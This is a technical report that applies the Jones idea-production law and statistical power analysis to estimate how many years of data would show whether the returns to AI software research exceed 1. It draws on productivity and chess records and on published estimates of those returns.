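# How many more years of data would pin down the returns to AI software research

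## The returns parameter and how uncertain it is now

AI systems improve for two broad reasons. Developers train and run them on more computing power, and researchers find better algorithms, training methods and data that get more performance from the same computing power. The software efficiency index (A) tracks the gains from research. It doubles when the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves. People still direct this research, with growing help from AI systems.

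If AI research were automated, AI systems would do all the research work of an AI developer. Better software would then amount to more research labour, which would produce still better software. In the simplest model, this loop accelerates if the returns parameter (r) is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The parameter is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, but most published estimates of r have ranges that include values both above and below 1. How many more years of data would settle the question depends on how researchers estimate r and on what would count as settling it.

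### The Jones law

The model behind nearly all of this work comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. It reads:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here I is research input, the effort that goes into improving software, measured as researchers, computing for experiments, or some combination. The exponent λ sets how strongly more input raises the rate of progress. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1 because people working on the same problem at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β sets how strongly past progress makes further progress harder. The constant θ sets the overall pace.

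In an invented example, θ = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and software efficiency A and research input I both start at 1, so A grows at 50% a year. If research input quadruples, the growth rate rises by a factor of 4^0.6, about 2.3, to 115%. If software efficiency quadruples instead and the input stays at 1, the growth rate halves to 25%, because the easy improvements are gone. Getting back to 50% a year then takes an input of about 3.17, which is 1.67 doublings. Two doublings of A therefore require 1.67 doublings of I to keep the growth rate constant, and the ratio of the two, 1.2, equals λ/β.

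The match is general. Suppose that A and I each grow at a constant rate, which is what "steady growth" means. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too, and the drag from A^(−β) must exactly cancel the push from I^λ. That happens only if β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of I. Rearranged:

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of I)

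An analyst who believes that a field is in steady growth can estimate r by dividing two growth rates, without knowing λ or β. In computer vision, software efficiency doubled about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. Erdil and colleagues divide the growth rates and get an r of 1.45, which implies that the number of researchers publishing in the field doubled about every 13 months.

### Why the line falls at 1

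So far I is something that people supply from outside. Under automated AI research, AI systems supply it, and the amount they supply depends on A. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* takes the plainest case, in which research input equals software efficiency times a fixed stock of computing, c. Put I = cA into the Jones law and the two powers of A merge:

growth rate of A = (constant) × A^(λ − β)

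While r stays above 1 (λ > β), each gain in A raises the growth rate, so the next gain comes sooner, and while r stays below 1 (λ < β), each gain lowers the growth rate. If r stayed above 1 indefinitely, the equation implies that A would become infinite in a finite time. That is physically impossible, so r must at some point fall below 1 as software nears whatever limits exist.

Whether the step I = cA is exact depends on what A measures. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider two cases. If A measures how efficiently a developer can run a system of given ability, doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers, and the step is exact. If A measures how efficiently a developer can train a system, doubling A yields a more capable system but no extra copies. The step then holds only if the effective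 number of researchers rises in proportion to those gains, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. Existing estimates for AI use training efficiency or something close to it, so their line at 1 is approximate, as Epoch AI also concedes.

The need for computing to run experiments is a more serious complication, because automating research does not by itself supply more machines. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) works through a case in which research input depends on labour to the power of one third and on experimental computing to the power of two thirds. Doubling labour alone then raises the input by only 26%, and the quantity to compare with 1 is r/3. An r of 1.9 gives 0.63, so progress slows instead of accelerating. This case is an illustration that the data do not establish. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent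 an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fits two models to records from four AI companies. In one, labour can substitute for computing. The other allows for the growing size of the experiments that matter, and it finds that labour and computing are strong complements, so a shortage of computing limits progress. The simple threshold is still the right place to start, because judging r/3 requires knowing r.

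### The present estimates

The rest of this report uses three statistical terms often. A standard error is how far an estimate would typically fall from the true value by chance alone if the study were repeated many times. A 90% credible interval is a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value, provided that the model is right and the analyst's starting beliefs (the "prior") were reasonable. Power is the chance that a study detects a real difference, and analysts commonly aim for 80%.

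Because r is a ratio, its uncertainty is easier to handle on a logarithmic scale. The log standard error is the standard error of the natural logarithm of r. A value of 0.1 means r is uncertain by roughly 10%, and a value of 0.33 means the true value could easily be 40% above the estimate or a little under 30% below it.

| Source | Field | Median r | 90% interval | Log standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
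| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.821 to 2.420 | 0.33 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.459 to 3.673 | 0.63 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.279 to 6.897 | 0.51 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.245 to 3.095 | 0.77 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.2 or more | 0.727 to 2.094 | 0.32 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | 1.2 or more | 0.380 to 2.708 | 0.60 |
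| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | about 1.9 | 1.069 to 3.212 | 0.33 |
| Forethought | AI software after automation | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 (outer bounds) | 0.63 |

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. SAT solvers search for values that make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best plan under linear constraints. The last two serve as comparisons from elsewhere in software, since they aren't AI research in the sense used here.

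The last column is this report's own calculation. For the credible intervals, it is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the upper end to the lower end, divided by 3.29, because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard errors on either side of the middle. This assumes that each estimate is bell-shaped on the log scale, which is only roughly true. The computer vision estimate from Erdil and colleagues, for example, has much fatter tails than its centre suggests. Its middle half runs from 1.243 to 1.597, and a bell curve fitted to that middle half would have a log standard error of only 0.19.

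The field labels on the Ho and Whitfill rows are partly inferred. Chan and colleagues quote the three intervals without naming the fields, and put the central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Ho and Whitfill list their fields in the same order as the table and report that language models have the highest central estimate and an interval wholly above 1. Only the last of the three intervals fits this description. The widths of the other two match the 2024 results for computer vision and reinforcement learning.

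Only SAT solvers and language models have intervals entirely above the threshold. The estimate for computer chess, the only software field with a detailed record over time, is about 0.83, slightly below the threshold.

### One growth rate and a prior

For each of the four fields in the 2024 paper, Erdil and colleagues had only one measurement of output, the average growth rate over the whole period, so these intervals don't show the scatter left over from a long run of observations. Software efficiency doubled every 9 months in computer vision, every 11 months in reinforcement learning (2015 to 2019), every 2 years in SAT solvers (1997 to 2018) and every 6.3 years in linear programming (1998 to 2018). The paper measured input by counting the people who had published on each subject. One growth rate cannot determine the three unknowns in the Jones law.

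The estimate of r also depends on the priors for λ and β, which are half-Cauchy distributions with a median of 1 and a very long upper tail. Before any data come in, these priors imply a 90% interval for r from 0.027 to 37.5, about three orders of magnitude. Adding one growth rate narrows the interval for computer vision to a factor of three.

That is a lot of narrowing for a single number, and some of it comes from an assumption. The paper set its model's time scale so that, before the output data were included, A and I would typically grow exponentially together. Under such growth r equals the ratio of growth rates, so the posterior medians end up fairly near that ratio: 1.44 against 1.45 in computer vision, and 1.58 against 1.66 in reinforcement learning. The paper notes that this choice of time scale matters a good deal. The log standard error of 0.33 therefore partly reflects how firmly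 one believes that computer vision was in steady growth. Another year of the same average growth rate would change it little. A year-by-year series would change it more, because analysts could then check whether growth was steady.

Ho and Whitfill use the same method, with counts of published papers as the input, so their estimates have the same limits. For language models, they also make a second estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. In logarithmic terms, computing grew by about 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85. With a weight of 0.67 on computing, research input grew by about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew by about 1.1, so r is about 0.96 (original arithmetic from their figures). Using the paper count instead gives an r of 1.9 for language models. The two calculations differ only in the series used to measure research input, and more years of data would not remove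 the doubt that such choices create.

The range in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), 0.4 to 3.6, gives the outer bounds of a guess that spreads probability evenly on the log scale; the middle 90% runs from about 0.45 to 3.2. (The log standard error in the table is the standard deviation of that even spread.) The median started as the computer vision figure of about 1.4, but it depends heavily on judgement about later adjustments. The paper doubled it because better training also makes systems more capable, then raised it to 4 for improvements that developers make after the main training run. It cut the figure to 3 because computing for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger machines to design for, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen by 2030. The final figure therefore already includes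 a discount for computing, which the other rows lack, and dividing it by three would count that discount twice.

### Two things "pinned down" could mean

One meaning of pinning down r is establishing whether it is above or below 1, and so whether fully automated research would accelerate or fade. For the usual two-sided test at the 5% level to have 80% power, the standard error of ln r must be no larger than the distance between ln r and zero, divided by 2.8 (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the power). That limit is 0.23 if the true r is 1.9, 0.12 if it is 1.39, and 0.065 if it is 1.2. The smallest standard error in the table is 0.32. With an error of about that size and a true r of 1.39, an analyst would have roughly a 17% chance of detecting that r exceeds 1. If r is exactly 1, more precise estimates still won't place it above or below 1.

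Pinning down the returns can also mean precisely estimating λ − β, the exponent that determines how fast the acceleration goes. Two worlds can have the same r but very different values of λ − β.

Chan and colleagues supply the standard calculation. They average the central estimates from the three fields of Ho and Whitfill and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. A tenfold rise in the growth rate needs about 8.5 doublings. For the first doubling they take 4.5 months, an estimate of how quickly software improvements alone now double training efficiency. They round up to nine doublings and add up the shrinking intervals:

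4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

With r still at 1.39 and λ set to 0.5, β drops to 0.36 and λ − β to 0.14. Each doubling then takes 91% as long as the one before, so the pace becomes ten times faster after about 24 doublings, which take about 44 months (original arithmetic, with the same 4.5-month start and the same assumption that r stays constant). By then efficiency has risen about 15 million-fold, a little over seven factors of ten, compared with about 370-fold in the 17-month version. Forethought guesses that software will have between six and sixteen factors of ten left to gain when full automation arrives, so at the low end the improvements would run out before the pace reached tenfold.

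A λ of 0.5 is not far-fetched, since Forethought uses 0.6 before applying a further discount for computing. The value of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers at a given moment more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and attribute them to limited data. They hope the ratio is reliable even where the separate exponents are not.

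The 2024 results support at least the second half of that. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues give 90% intervals of 0.29 to 6.02 for λ and 0.22 to 4.05 for β. Using the table's conversion, both have log standard errors of about 0.9, nearly three times the figure for r. With r held at 1.39, the wait for a tenfold pace ranges from about 6 months to about 74 across the interval for λ (again this report's own calculation).

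The ratio is better known than its parts because growth has been steady. When A and I both rise exponentially, their logarithms rise in proportion, and a strong effect of input combined with a strong drag from past progress produces the same curve as a weak effect with a weak drag. The data therefore determine λ/β but not the size of λ or β. To separate them, an analyst needs periods in which research input speeds up or slows down and software efficiency has not yet adjusted. With a record of perfectly steady growth, however long, an analyst could not tell the 17-month case from the 44-month case.

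## Statistical theory: how many years a given level of noise requires

In steady growth, r is the growth rate of software efficiency (gA) divided by the growth rate of research input (gI). Luck distorts gA over a short record, because an unusually good or bad run of discoveries makes growth look faster or slower than it is. A longer record averages out more of the luck. Statisticians use a power analysis to work out in advance how long the record has to be. Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, set out the method for ecologists who track the abundance of animals. They can use the scatter of the samples and the rate of change to compute either the chance of detecting a trend or the smallest number of samples needed to detect it.

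The year counts for AI software in this section are original calculations using the same method. They assume that gI is known exactly and that r stays constant over the period of the data. They also assume that gA is 1.1 a year in logarithmic terms, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for language models, which means software efficiency roughly triples every year. If the true r is 1.2, 1.5 or 1.9, research input then grows by 0.92, 0.73 or 0.58 a year, also in logarithmic terms. Real data on research input are far less certain, so these year counts account only for random noise.

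### From the precision of r to the precision of growth

Since r = gA/gI, ln r = ln gA − ln gI. With gI known, all the error in ln r comes from gA, and a small error in gA changes ln gA by that error divided by gA:

log standard error of r = (standard error of gA) / gA

As before, distinguishing r from 1 requires a log standard error of at most |ln r|/2.80. Multiplying this by 1.1 gives the largest allowable standard error for the growth rate gA, which is 0.07 a year for an r of 1.2 and 0.25 a year for an r of 1.9.

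### Permanent shocks

If ln A rises by an average of 1.1 a year, plus or minus a random shock that later years don't offset, it follows a random walk with drift. A lucky discovery that adds 0.3 to ln A then makes software permanently 35% more efficient than it would otherwise have been.

Let s be the standard deviation of one year's shock. Independent shocks partly cancel, so over T years their sum has a standard deviation of s√T, not sT. (This is why the unit of s is "per root-year".) The average growth rate is the total rise in ln A divided by T, so its standard error is s√T/T, or s/√T. Setting s/(gA√T) equal to |ln r|/2.80 and solving for T gives the length of record:

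T = (2.80 × s / (gA × |ln r|))²

If r is 1.2 and s is 0.5, the numerator is 1.40 and the denominator is 1.1 × 0.182, or 0.20. The ratio is 6.98, and squaring it gives 49 years.

| True r | Years if s = 0.25 | Years if s = 0.5 | Years if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 45 | 178 | 713 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 49 | 195 |
| 1.39 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 39 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

Because of the square, doubling the noise quadruples T, and so does halving the distance between ln r and zero. The sign of ln r doesn't matter, so an r of 0.83 takes as long to distinguish from 1 as an r of 1.2. T includes the years of data already collected. If Ho and Whitfill's three years of OpenAI figures counted towards it and s were 0.5, the remaining wait would be 46 years for an r of 1.2, 7 years for 1.5 and 1 year for 1.9.

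With an s of 0.5, software efficiency grows between 1.8-fold and 5-fold in about two years out of three. The range is 2.3-fold to 3.9-fold with an s of 0.25, and 1.1-fold to 8.2-fold with an s of 1. If the shocks follow a bell curve, an s of 1 also implies that software efficiency falls in about one year in seven. That is hard to believe, since developers can keep using last year's algorithm. A large s could more plausibly come from occasional leaps, such as the one in 2020 when the developers of the chess program Stockfish added a neural network to judge positions.

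Sudden leaps in progress can increase the number of years needed beyond what the table shows. To allow for them, Erdil and colleagues model chess progress with "stable" distributions, a family with a parameter α that equals 2 for the bell curve and is lower when extreme events are more common. When α is below 2, the variance is infinite, and the error of an average falls in proportion to T^(1/α − 1) instead of following the s/√T rule. At an α of 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as many years, compared with four times as many for the bell curve.

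The table also overstates the precision of short records because it divides the error in gA by gA. This treats the logarithm as a straight line, which is accurate for errors of a few percent but less accurate for the 23% error allowed when r is 1.9. Comparing gA directly with gI avoids the approximation and gives T = (2.80 × s / (gA − gI))². With an s of 0.5, the waits rise from 49, 10 and 4 years to 58, 15 and 7. An analyst who has only one reading a year and must estimate s from those readings needs about two more years in each case.

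### Why frequent readings do not replace years

If shocks are permanent, measuring software efficiency every month would do almost nothing to improve the estimate of r, even though AI developers release models many times a year. The average growth rate is the sum of the monthly changes in ln A divided by the length of the record. In that sum, (February − January) + (March − February) + (April − March) and so on, every reading except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The average growth rate therefore depends only on the first reading, the last reading and the time between them.

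Economists met this problem in the stock market. Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, showed that if returns have a constant mean and variance, the variance of the estimated mean is the yearly variance divided by the number of years, however many observations are taken in that time. In his data, which ran from July 1926 to June 1978, American stocks returned on average 8.15% a year more than Treasury bills, with a yearly standard deviation of about 20.4%. By the s/√T rule, those 52 years give a standard error of 2.8 percentage points and a 95% range of roughly 2.6% to 13.7% (original arithmetic). Merton fitted three different models of the expected return, which averaged 8.28%, 10.36% and 12.04% a year, and thought it unlikely that the realized returns could reject any of them.

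AI software is a much easier case than the stock market, provided that s is anywhere near the values in the table. The number of years required depends on the ratio of noise to growth, s/gA. This ratio is about 2.5 in Merton's data and 0.45 for software with an s of 0.5. If it were as high for software as for stocks, detecting an r of 1.2 would take about 1,500 years.

Frequent readings do help estimate s. Merton calculated that a variance estimate from yearly returns has about nineteen times the standard deviation of one from daily returns over the same period. Three years of monthly readings of software efficiency would determine s to within about 12%, if the readings were exact. An analyst could therefore learn fairly early how long it will take to estimate r, but could not shorten that time.

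Dividing the record into shorter intervals helps only up to a point. Merton pointed out that a newspaper's closing price may come from a trade made an hour before the close. This mismatch hardly matters over a week, but over a six-hour trading day it distorts the estimated variance by about 17%. The equivalent in AI is the delay between researchers finding an improvement and the release of a model that uses it. If that delay varies by several months, month-to-month changes reflect release schedules more than they reflect s.

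Measurement error, the gap between true software efficiency and the recorded figure, behaves quite differently. If it is drawn afresh at each reading, it doesn't build up. One reading that is 30% too high has no effect on the next. An analyst can fit a straight line to ln A over time, and many independent errors then largely cancel. For n evenly spaced readings over T years, each with an error of size m, the standard error of the slope is about:

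√12 × m / (T × √n)

The √12 appears because dates spread evenly over T years have a standard deviation of T/√12, and a slope can be estimated more precisely when the dates are more spread out. If m is 0.3, readings are typically off by about 30%. Over five years, quarterly readings then give an error in gA of 0.046 a year, and monthly readings give 0.027. Permanent shocks with an s of 0.5 leave an error of 0.22 over the same five years, regardless of how frequent the readings are.

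If measurement error were the only noise, detecting an r of 1.2 would take a little under four years of quarterly readings, or about two and a half years of monthly ones. Running more evaluations is an easy way to reduce this error, but only to the extent that the errors are independent. Twelve readings from one flawed benchmark can share the same flaw, which averaging would not remove.

### How the Jones law makes shocks fade

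The Jones law, in which past progress makes further progress harder, implies that the effects of ordinary luck fade. Suppose a lucky discovery lifts A 10% above its long-run path while research input carries on as before. Some of the improvements that researchers would have found next are now already in use. With a β of 1, growth is about 9% slower than it would be on the path, and it stays slower until A is back on the path. After a setback, growth is faster until A catches up, because researchers can still find the easy improvements they missed.

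Let x be the gap between ln A and its long-run path. The Jones law makes the growth rate of A equal to gA × e^(−βx), which for small gaps is close to gA × (1 − βx). The growth rate of the path itself is gA. Subtracting one from the other leaves the change in the gap:

change in x per year = −β × gA × x

The gap therefore closes at a rate of β × gA a year. With a gA of 1.1 and a β of 1, half of any shock disappears in under eight months. That β is close to the median of 0.985 that Erdil and colleagues found for computer vision. Their interval is wide, and at its low end, 0.224, half of a shock takes 2.8 years to disappear.

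Erdil and colleagues' noisy versions of the law have this property because they add the random shocks to A^β instead of to ln A. A^β grows at a rate of β × gA, so a shock added today becomes a shrinking share of the total, and its effect on ln A fades at that rate. In the version they use for computer vision, new shocks also stay the same size relative to A as long as growth is steady, which matches the constant s assumed here.

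However, this argument holds only if θ, the constant that sets the overall pace of research, doesn't change. The effect of a discovery fades if it takes one improvement from a fixed stock, but a discovery that opens up a new stock of improvements is better described as a rise in θ, which shifts the whole long-run path upward. Under the Jones law, a 10% rise in θ eventually leaves A permanently 10% higher if β is 1, and 53% higher if β is 0.224. So anyone who expects shocks to AI software to fade is assuming that its big discoveries mostly came from an existing stock.

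### The wait when shocks revert

Reverting shocks make the record behave, in the long run, like a series with independent measurement error. Each shock lasts for about 1/(β × gA) years and then drops out, so widely separated readings have nearly unrelated errors. For a record much longer than that, the standard error of a fitted trend is:

√12 × s / (β × gA × T^1.5)

The important change is the power of T. A record four times as long cuts the error to an eighth, where with permanent shocks it would cut it only to a half. Dividing by gA and setting the result equal to |ln r|/2.80 gives the wait:

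T = (2.80 × √12 × s / (β × gA² × |ln r|))^(2/3)

Environmental scientists have used a rule of this form since the 1990s. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, wanted to know how many years of monthly data it takes to detect a slow change in quantities such as ozone or ultraviolet radiation. Their formula is:

years = (3.3 × (noise / yearly trend) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)))^(2/3)

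Here φ is the correlation between one month's noise and the next month's. The multiplier is 3.3 because the power is set at 90% instead of 80%. The √12 cancels because there are twelve readings in a year. With noise of 10% and a trend of 5% per decade, the wait is 16.3 years if successive months are unrelated and 23.4 years if φ is 0.5. An analyst who ignored that correlation would expect an answer seven years too soon. With the noise and correlation implied by the Jones law, and with 2.80 in place of 3.3, this formula gives the same waits as the formula for r.

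If s is 0.5 and β is 1, those waits are about 8 years for an r of 1.2, 5 years for an r of 1.5 and 3 years for an r of 1.9. For an r of 1.2, the wait is about 21 years if β is 0.224 and about 3 years if β is 4.05, the top of the computer vision interval.

These are also large-sample approximations, and they are clearly wrong when reversion is slow and the record is short. With a β of 0.224 and an r of 1.9, the formula for fading shocks gives 9 years, while the formula for permanent shocks gives 4. Fading shocks cannot require more data than permanent shocks of the same size, so 9 must be too high. The approximation fails because shocks that revert this slowly barely fade within a few years.

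A single expression covers the whole range. Write κ for the reversion rate, β × gA. The smallest standard error that an unbiased fit of the trend can reach is the square root of:

s² / (T + κT²/2 + κ²T³/12)

When κ is zero, only the T term remains, and the error is s/√T. When the record is long, the last term dominates and gives the trend formula. The table lists the short formulas beside waits computed from this expression, with gA compared directly with gI. The fuller calculation assumes continuous, exact readings and a known β, so it describes the best an analyst could do.

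| Shocks (s = 0.5) | Method | Years if r = 1.2 | Years if r = 1.5 | Years if r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Short formula | 49 | 10 | 4 |
| Permanent | Fuller calculation | 58 | 15 | 7 |
| Reverting, β = 0.224 | Short formula | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| Reverting, β = 0.224 | Fuller calculation | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| Reverting, β = 1 | Short formula | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Reverting, β = 1 | Fuller calculation | 6.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

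The true r affects the wait far more when shocks are permanent. By the short formulas, an r of 1.2 rather than 1.9 multiplies the wait by 12 with permanent shocks, but only by 2.3 with reverting ones. The size of the shocks, s, also matters more when they are permanent, since doubling it multiplies the wait by 4, compared with 1.6 when they revert.

Even when shocks revert, sudden breaks in the data can add years to the wait. In environmental records, a break might come from a new instrument or a volcanic eruption. Weatherhead and colleagues found that such a break can lengthen the wait by 50% or more, because the analyst has to estimate the size of the jump from the same data as the trend. The same problem arises in AI whenever evaluators drop a benchmark that has become too easy and splice a new one onto the series. For an r of 1.2, a 50% longer wait would mean 12 years instead of 8.

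### Telling one kind of shock from the other

Shiller and Perron (1985), in *Testing the random walk hypothesis*, examined tests of whether shocks to a series persist, as in a random walk, or fade as the series returns to its mean. They held the time span fixed and varied how often the series was observed. They found that, over a substantial range of cases, the power of two of the tests depended more on the span than on the number of observations. The power of a third test, which counts runs of ups and downs, fell rapidly once the observations became too frequent.

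With frequent and exact readings, the standard error of an estimated reversion rate κ is about √(2κ/T), which again does not depend on the number of readings. Distinguishing κ from zero with 80% power requires a T of about 15.7/κ. For AI software, this rough calculation gives 14 years if β is 1 and 64 years if β is 0.224. Both figures are probably too low, because the calculation uses a bell-curve approximation that is poor when κ is near zero, and a real test must also estimate the trend. The 8-year estimate for detecting an r of 1.2 assumes that shocks fade, and confirming that assumption would take longer than 8 years.

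That assumption can lead an analyst to badly understate the uncertainty when it is wrong. Suppose that r is exactly 1 and that shocks are permanent, with an s of 0.5. An analyst fits a straight line to eight years of data and assumes that shocks fade as they would with a β of 1. The analyst calculates a log standard error of 0.063, but the true one is 0.18. A test designed to wrongly reject r = 1 only 5% of the time would then do so about 48% of the time.

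Phillips and Durlauf (1988) analyzed this mistake mathematically in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*. They showed that some standard tests are poor at telling a fixed trend from a random walk, and found the Durbin-Watson statistic more useful. It measures how closely each deviation from the fitted line resembles the one before it. A strong resemblance is a sign that the shocks may not be fading.

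Other econometricians have looked for methods that don't require choosing between reverting and permanent shocks in advance. Canjels and Watson (1997), in *Estimating Deterministic Trends In The Presence Of Serially Correlated Errors*, compared the theory for each kind of shock and argued that the most useful approximations treat shocks as very nearly permanent. With a β of 0.224, shocks to AI software would fit that description for at least the first decade. *Estimating deterministic trends with an integrated or stationary noise component* (2009) proposes a test of a trend's slope that works without knowing which kind of shock is present. The method estimates how much of each shock carries over into the next period, and sets that share to exactly 1 whenever the estimate is close to 1. This guards against the false alarms just described, but it can't restore the precision lost to permanent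 shocks, so if the shocks are permanent, the longer wait is still necessary.

Real records may well contain both reverting and permanent shocks. Satellite positioning stations measure the slow movement of the Earth's crust, and Bos and Fernandes (2015), in *Investigation of Random Walk Noise in GNSS Time-series*, report that a small random-walk component has begun to appear as these records have grown longer. Even a small one can significantly affect the error of the estimated trend. The same would hold for software. When reverting shocks have an s of 0.5 and a β of 1, it takes 8 years to reveal an r of 1.2. Adding permanent shocks half that size raises the wait to between 14 and 15 years, and most of the error that remains by then comes from the permanent shocks.

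Anyone planning such a study would therefore have to give a range of waiting times. Weatherhead and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem with ozone measurements at Tateno in Japan, where the formula gave 13.6 years. When only two years of data were available to estimate the month-to-month correlation, the 95% range around that figure was 9 to 20 years. Five years of data narrowed it to about 11 to 17 years.

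For AI software, the range of years required is modest if r is far above 1 and very wide if it isn't. With an s of 0.5 and an r of 1.9, the fuller calculation gives 2.4 to 7 years, depending on whether shocks are permanent or fade as they would with a β of 1. With an r of 1.2, the same uncertainty about shocks gives a range of 6.5 to 58 years. With an r of 1.1, even the short formulas, which give shorter waits than the fuller calculation when shocks are permanent, give a range of 12 to 178 years.

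## What 66 years of productivity data and 11 years of chess data delivered

The waiting times given so far depend on guesses about how noisy progress is, but two fields already have years of data. Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones law, with random shocks, to US productivity from 1948 to 2014 and to the chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. Their estimates are below, with standard errors in brackets.

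| | US productivity | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| β | 5.42 (2.51) | 0.476 (0.066) |
| λ | 1.33 (0.82) | 0.392 (0.079) |
| r | 0.245 (17.4) | 0.825 (0.15) |
| r, if λ must be positive | 0.251 (0.056) | not needed |

### American productivity

In the American data, total factor productivity takes the place of software efficiency. It is the part of economic output that labour and capital don't account for. Both the productivity and research series come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which argues that each researcher now contributes far less to growth than in the past. In its best-known example, doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

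The measure of research input for the whole economy is national spending on "intellectual property products" divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Most of this spending is research and development, but *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, notes that it also covers software, music, books and films.

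Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 0.27. A year-by-year fit should give a better estimate. Erdil and colleagues couldn't use an ordinary regression because it needs the logarithm of each period's growth, and productivity fell between 1976 and 1983. They instead used maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed series most probable. They estimated the standard errors with a bootstrap, refitting the model 100 times to resampled data and measuring how far the results spread.

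The standard error for r is as large as 17.4 because β comes out close to zero in some of the refits, and dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any value. Erdil and colleagues point out that the true standard error is infinite, because r is roughly the ratio of two quantities with bell-shaped distributions. The 17.4 is just what one batch of 100 refits happened to produce.

In six of the 100 refits, λ was negative, which would mean that extra research slows progress. Excluding those six lowers the standard error to 0.056, or a log standard error of about 0.22. So 66 years of data give an estimate of r with a standard error of about 22%, if we already assume that research input speeds up productivity growth.

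The data give little support to the belief that research input has an effect. If it had none (λ = 0), a fit at least this favourable to an effect would still turn up about 13% of the time. Erdil and colleagues think an input series should at least allow λ = 0 to be rejected before anyone uses it for predictions, and this series does not. The estimate of λ is 1.6 standard errors from zero, and 80% power requires 2.8. If the true λ is 1.33 and the error keeps falling with the square root of the length of the record, reaching 80% power would take a record about 197 years long, ending in roughly 2145 (original calculation).

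### Why 67 readings count as three

Productivity and research input rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. This is close to perfectly steady growth, under which more years of data cannot separate λ from β.

Erdil and colleagues give a rule for how much correlation between the two series reduces the effective sample for separating λ from β. If ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the series, the sample is effectively multiplied by 1 − ρ². That factor is the share of the variation in one series that the other doesn't account for, and only that share helps separate the two effects. In the American data ρ is 0.974, so the factor is 0.051, which cuts 67 yearly readings to about three. At that correlation, matching the precision of 67 uncorrelated readings would take about 1,300 years of data. A correlation of 0.5 would leave three quarters of the sample, 0.9 about a fifth, and 0.99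 a fiftieth.

This problem has little effect on the ratio λ/β. In the regression version of the law, the matrix algebra that produces the factor of 1 − ρ² also implies a correlation of 0.974 between the errors in λ and β. A sample that makes the estimate of λ too high also makes the estimate of β too high, so most of the error cancels in the ratio. If the two errors were independent, the log standard error of r would be about 0.77 instead of 0.22 (original arithmetic, treating the errors as small).

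With 66 years of productivity data, r is below 1 by more than six standard errors on the log scale if λ is positive, and 13 or 14 years would have been enough to show that r is below 1. The estimate of λ − β, the exponent that sets the speed of any acceleration, remains imprecise, with a 95% range from about −7.5 to −0.7 (original calculation, using the errors and the correlation above). That width is harmless here because the whole range is below zero. Estimates of λ − β for AI software are close to zero, so the same relative uncertainty would be consistent with anything from a fade to a fast acceleration.

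American productivity was also an easy case because its r, 0.25, is far from 1. A log standard error of 0.22 would be just small enough to show that an r of 1.9 exceeds 1, but more than three times too large to show the same for an r of 1.2.

### Whether the productivity series measure the right things

The 22% covers only chance error. It also depends on the assumption that dividing research spending by graduates' earnings gives the right input, and Bloom and colleagues tried alternatives. With λ set to 1, their published estimate of β for the whole economy is about 3.1, so r is 0.32. They worried that as more people went to college, the average graduate became less able, so graduate earnings understated the rise in pay for a given level of talent. In the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), they therefore raise the growth of the wage series by one percentage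 point a year, which lowers β to 2.5 and raises r to 0.40. Dividing by national income per person instead gives a β of 2.6.

Bloom and colleagues call these results broadly similar, which is true for their purpose because research productivity falls steeply either way. But the choice of wage series, which is debatable, moves the estimate of r from 0.32 to 0.40, or about 0.21 on the log scale. That is as large as all the chance error left after 66 years of data.

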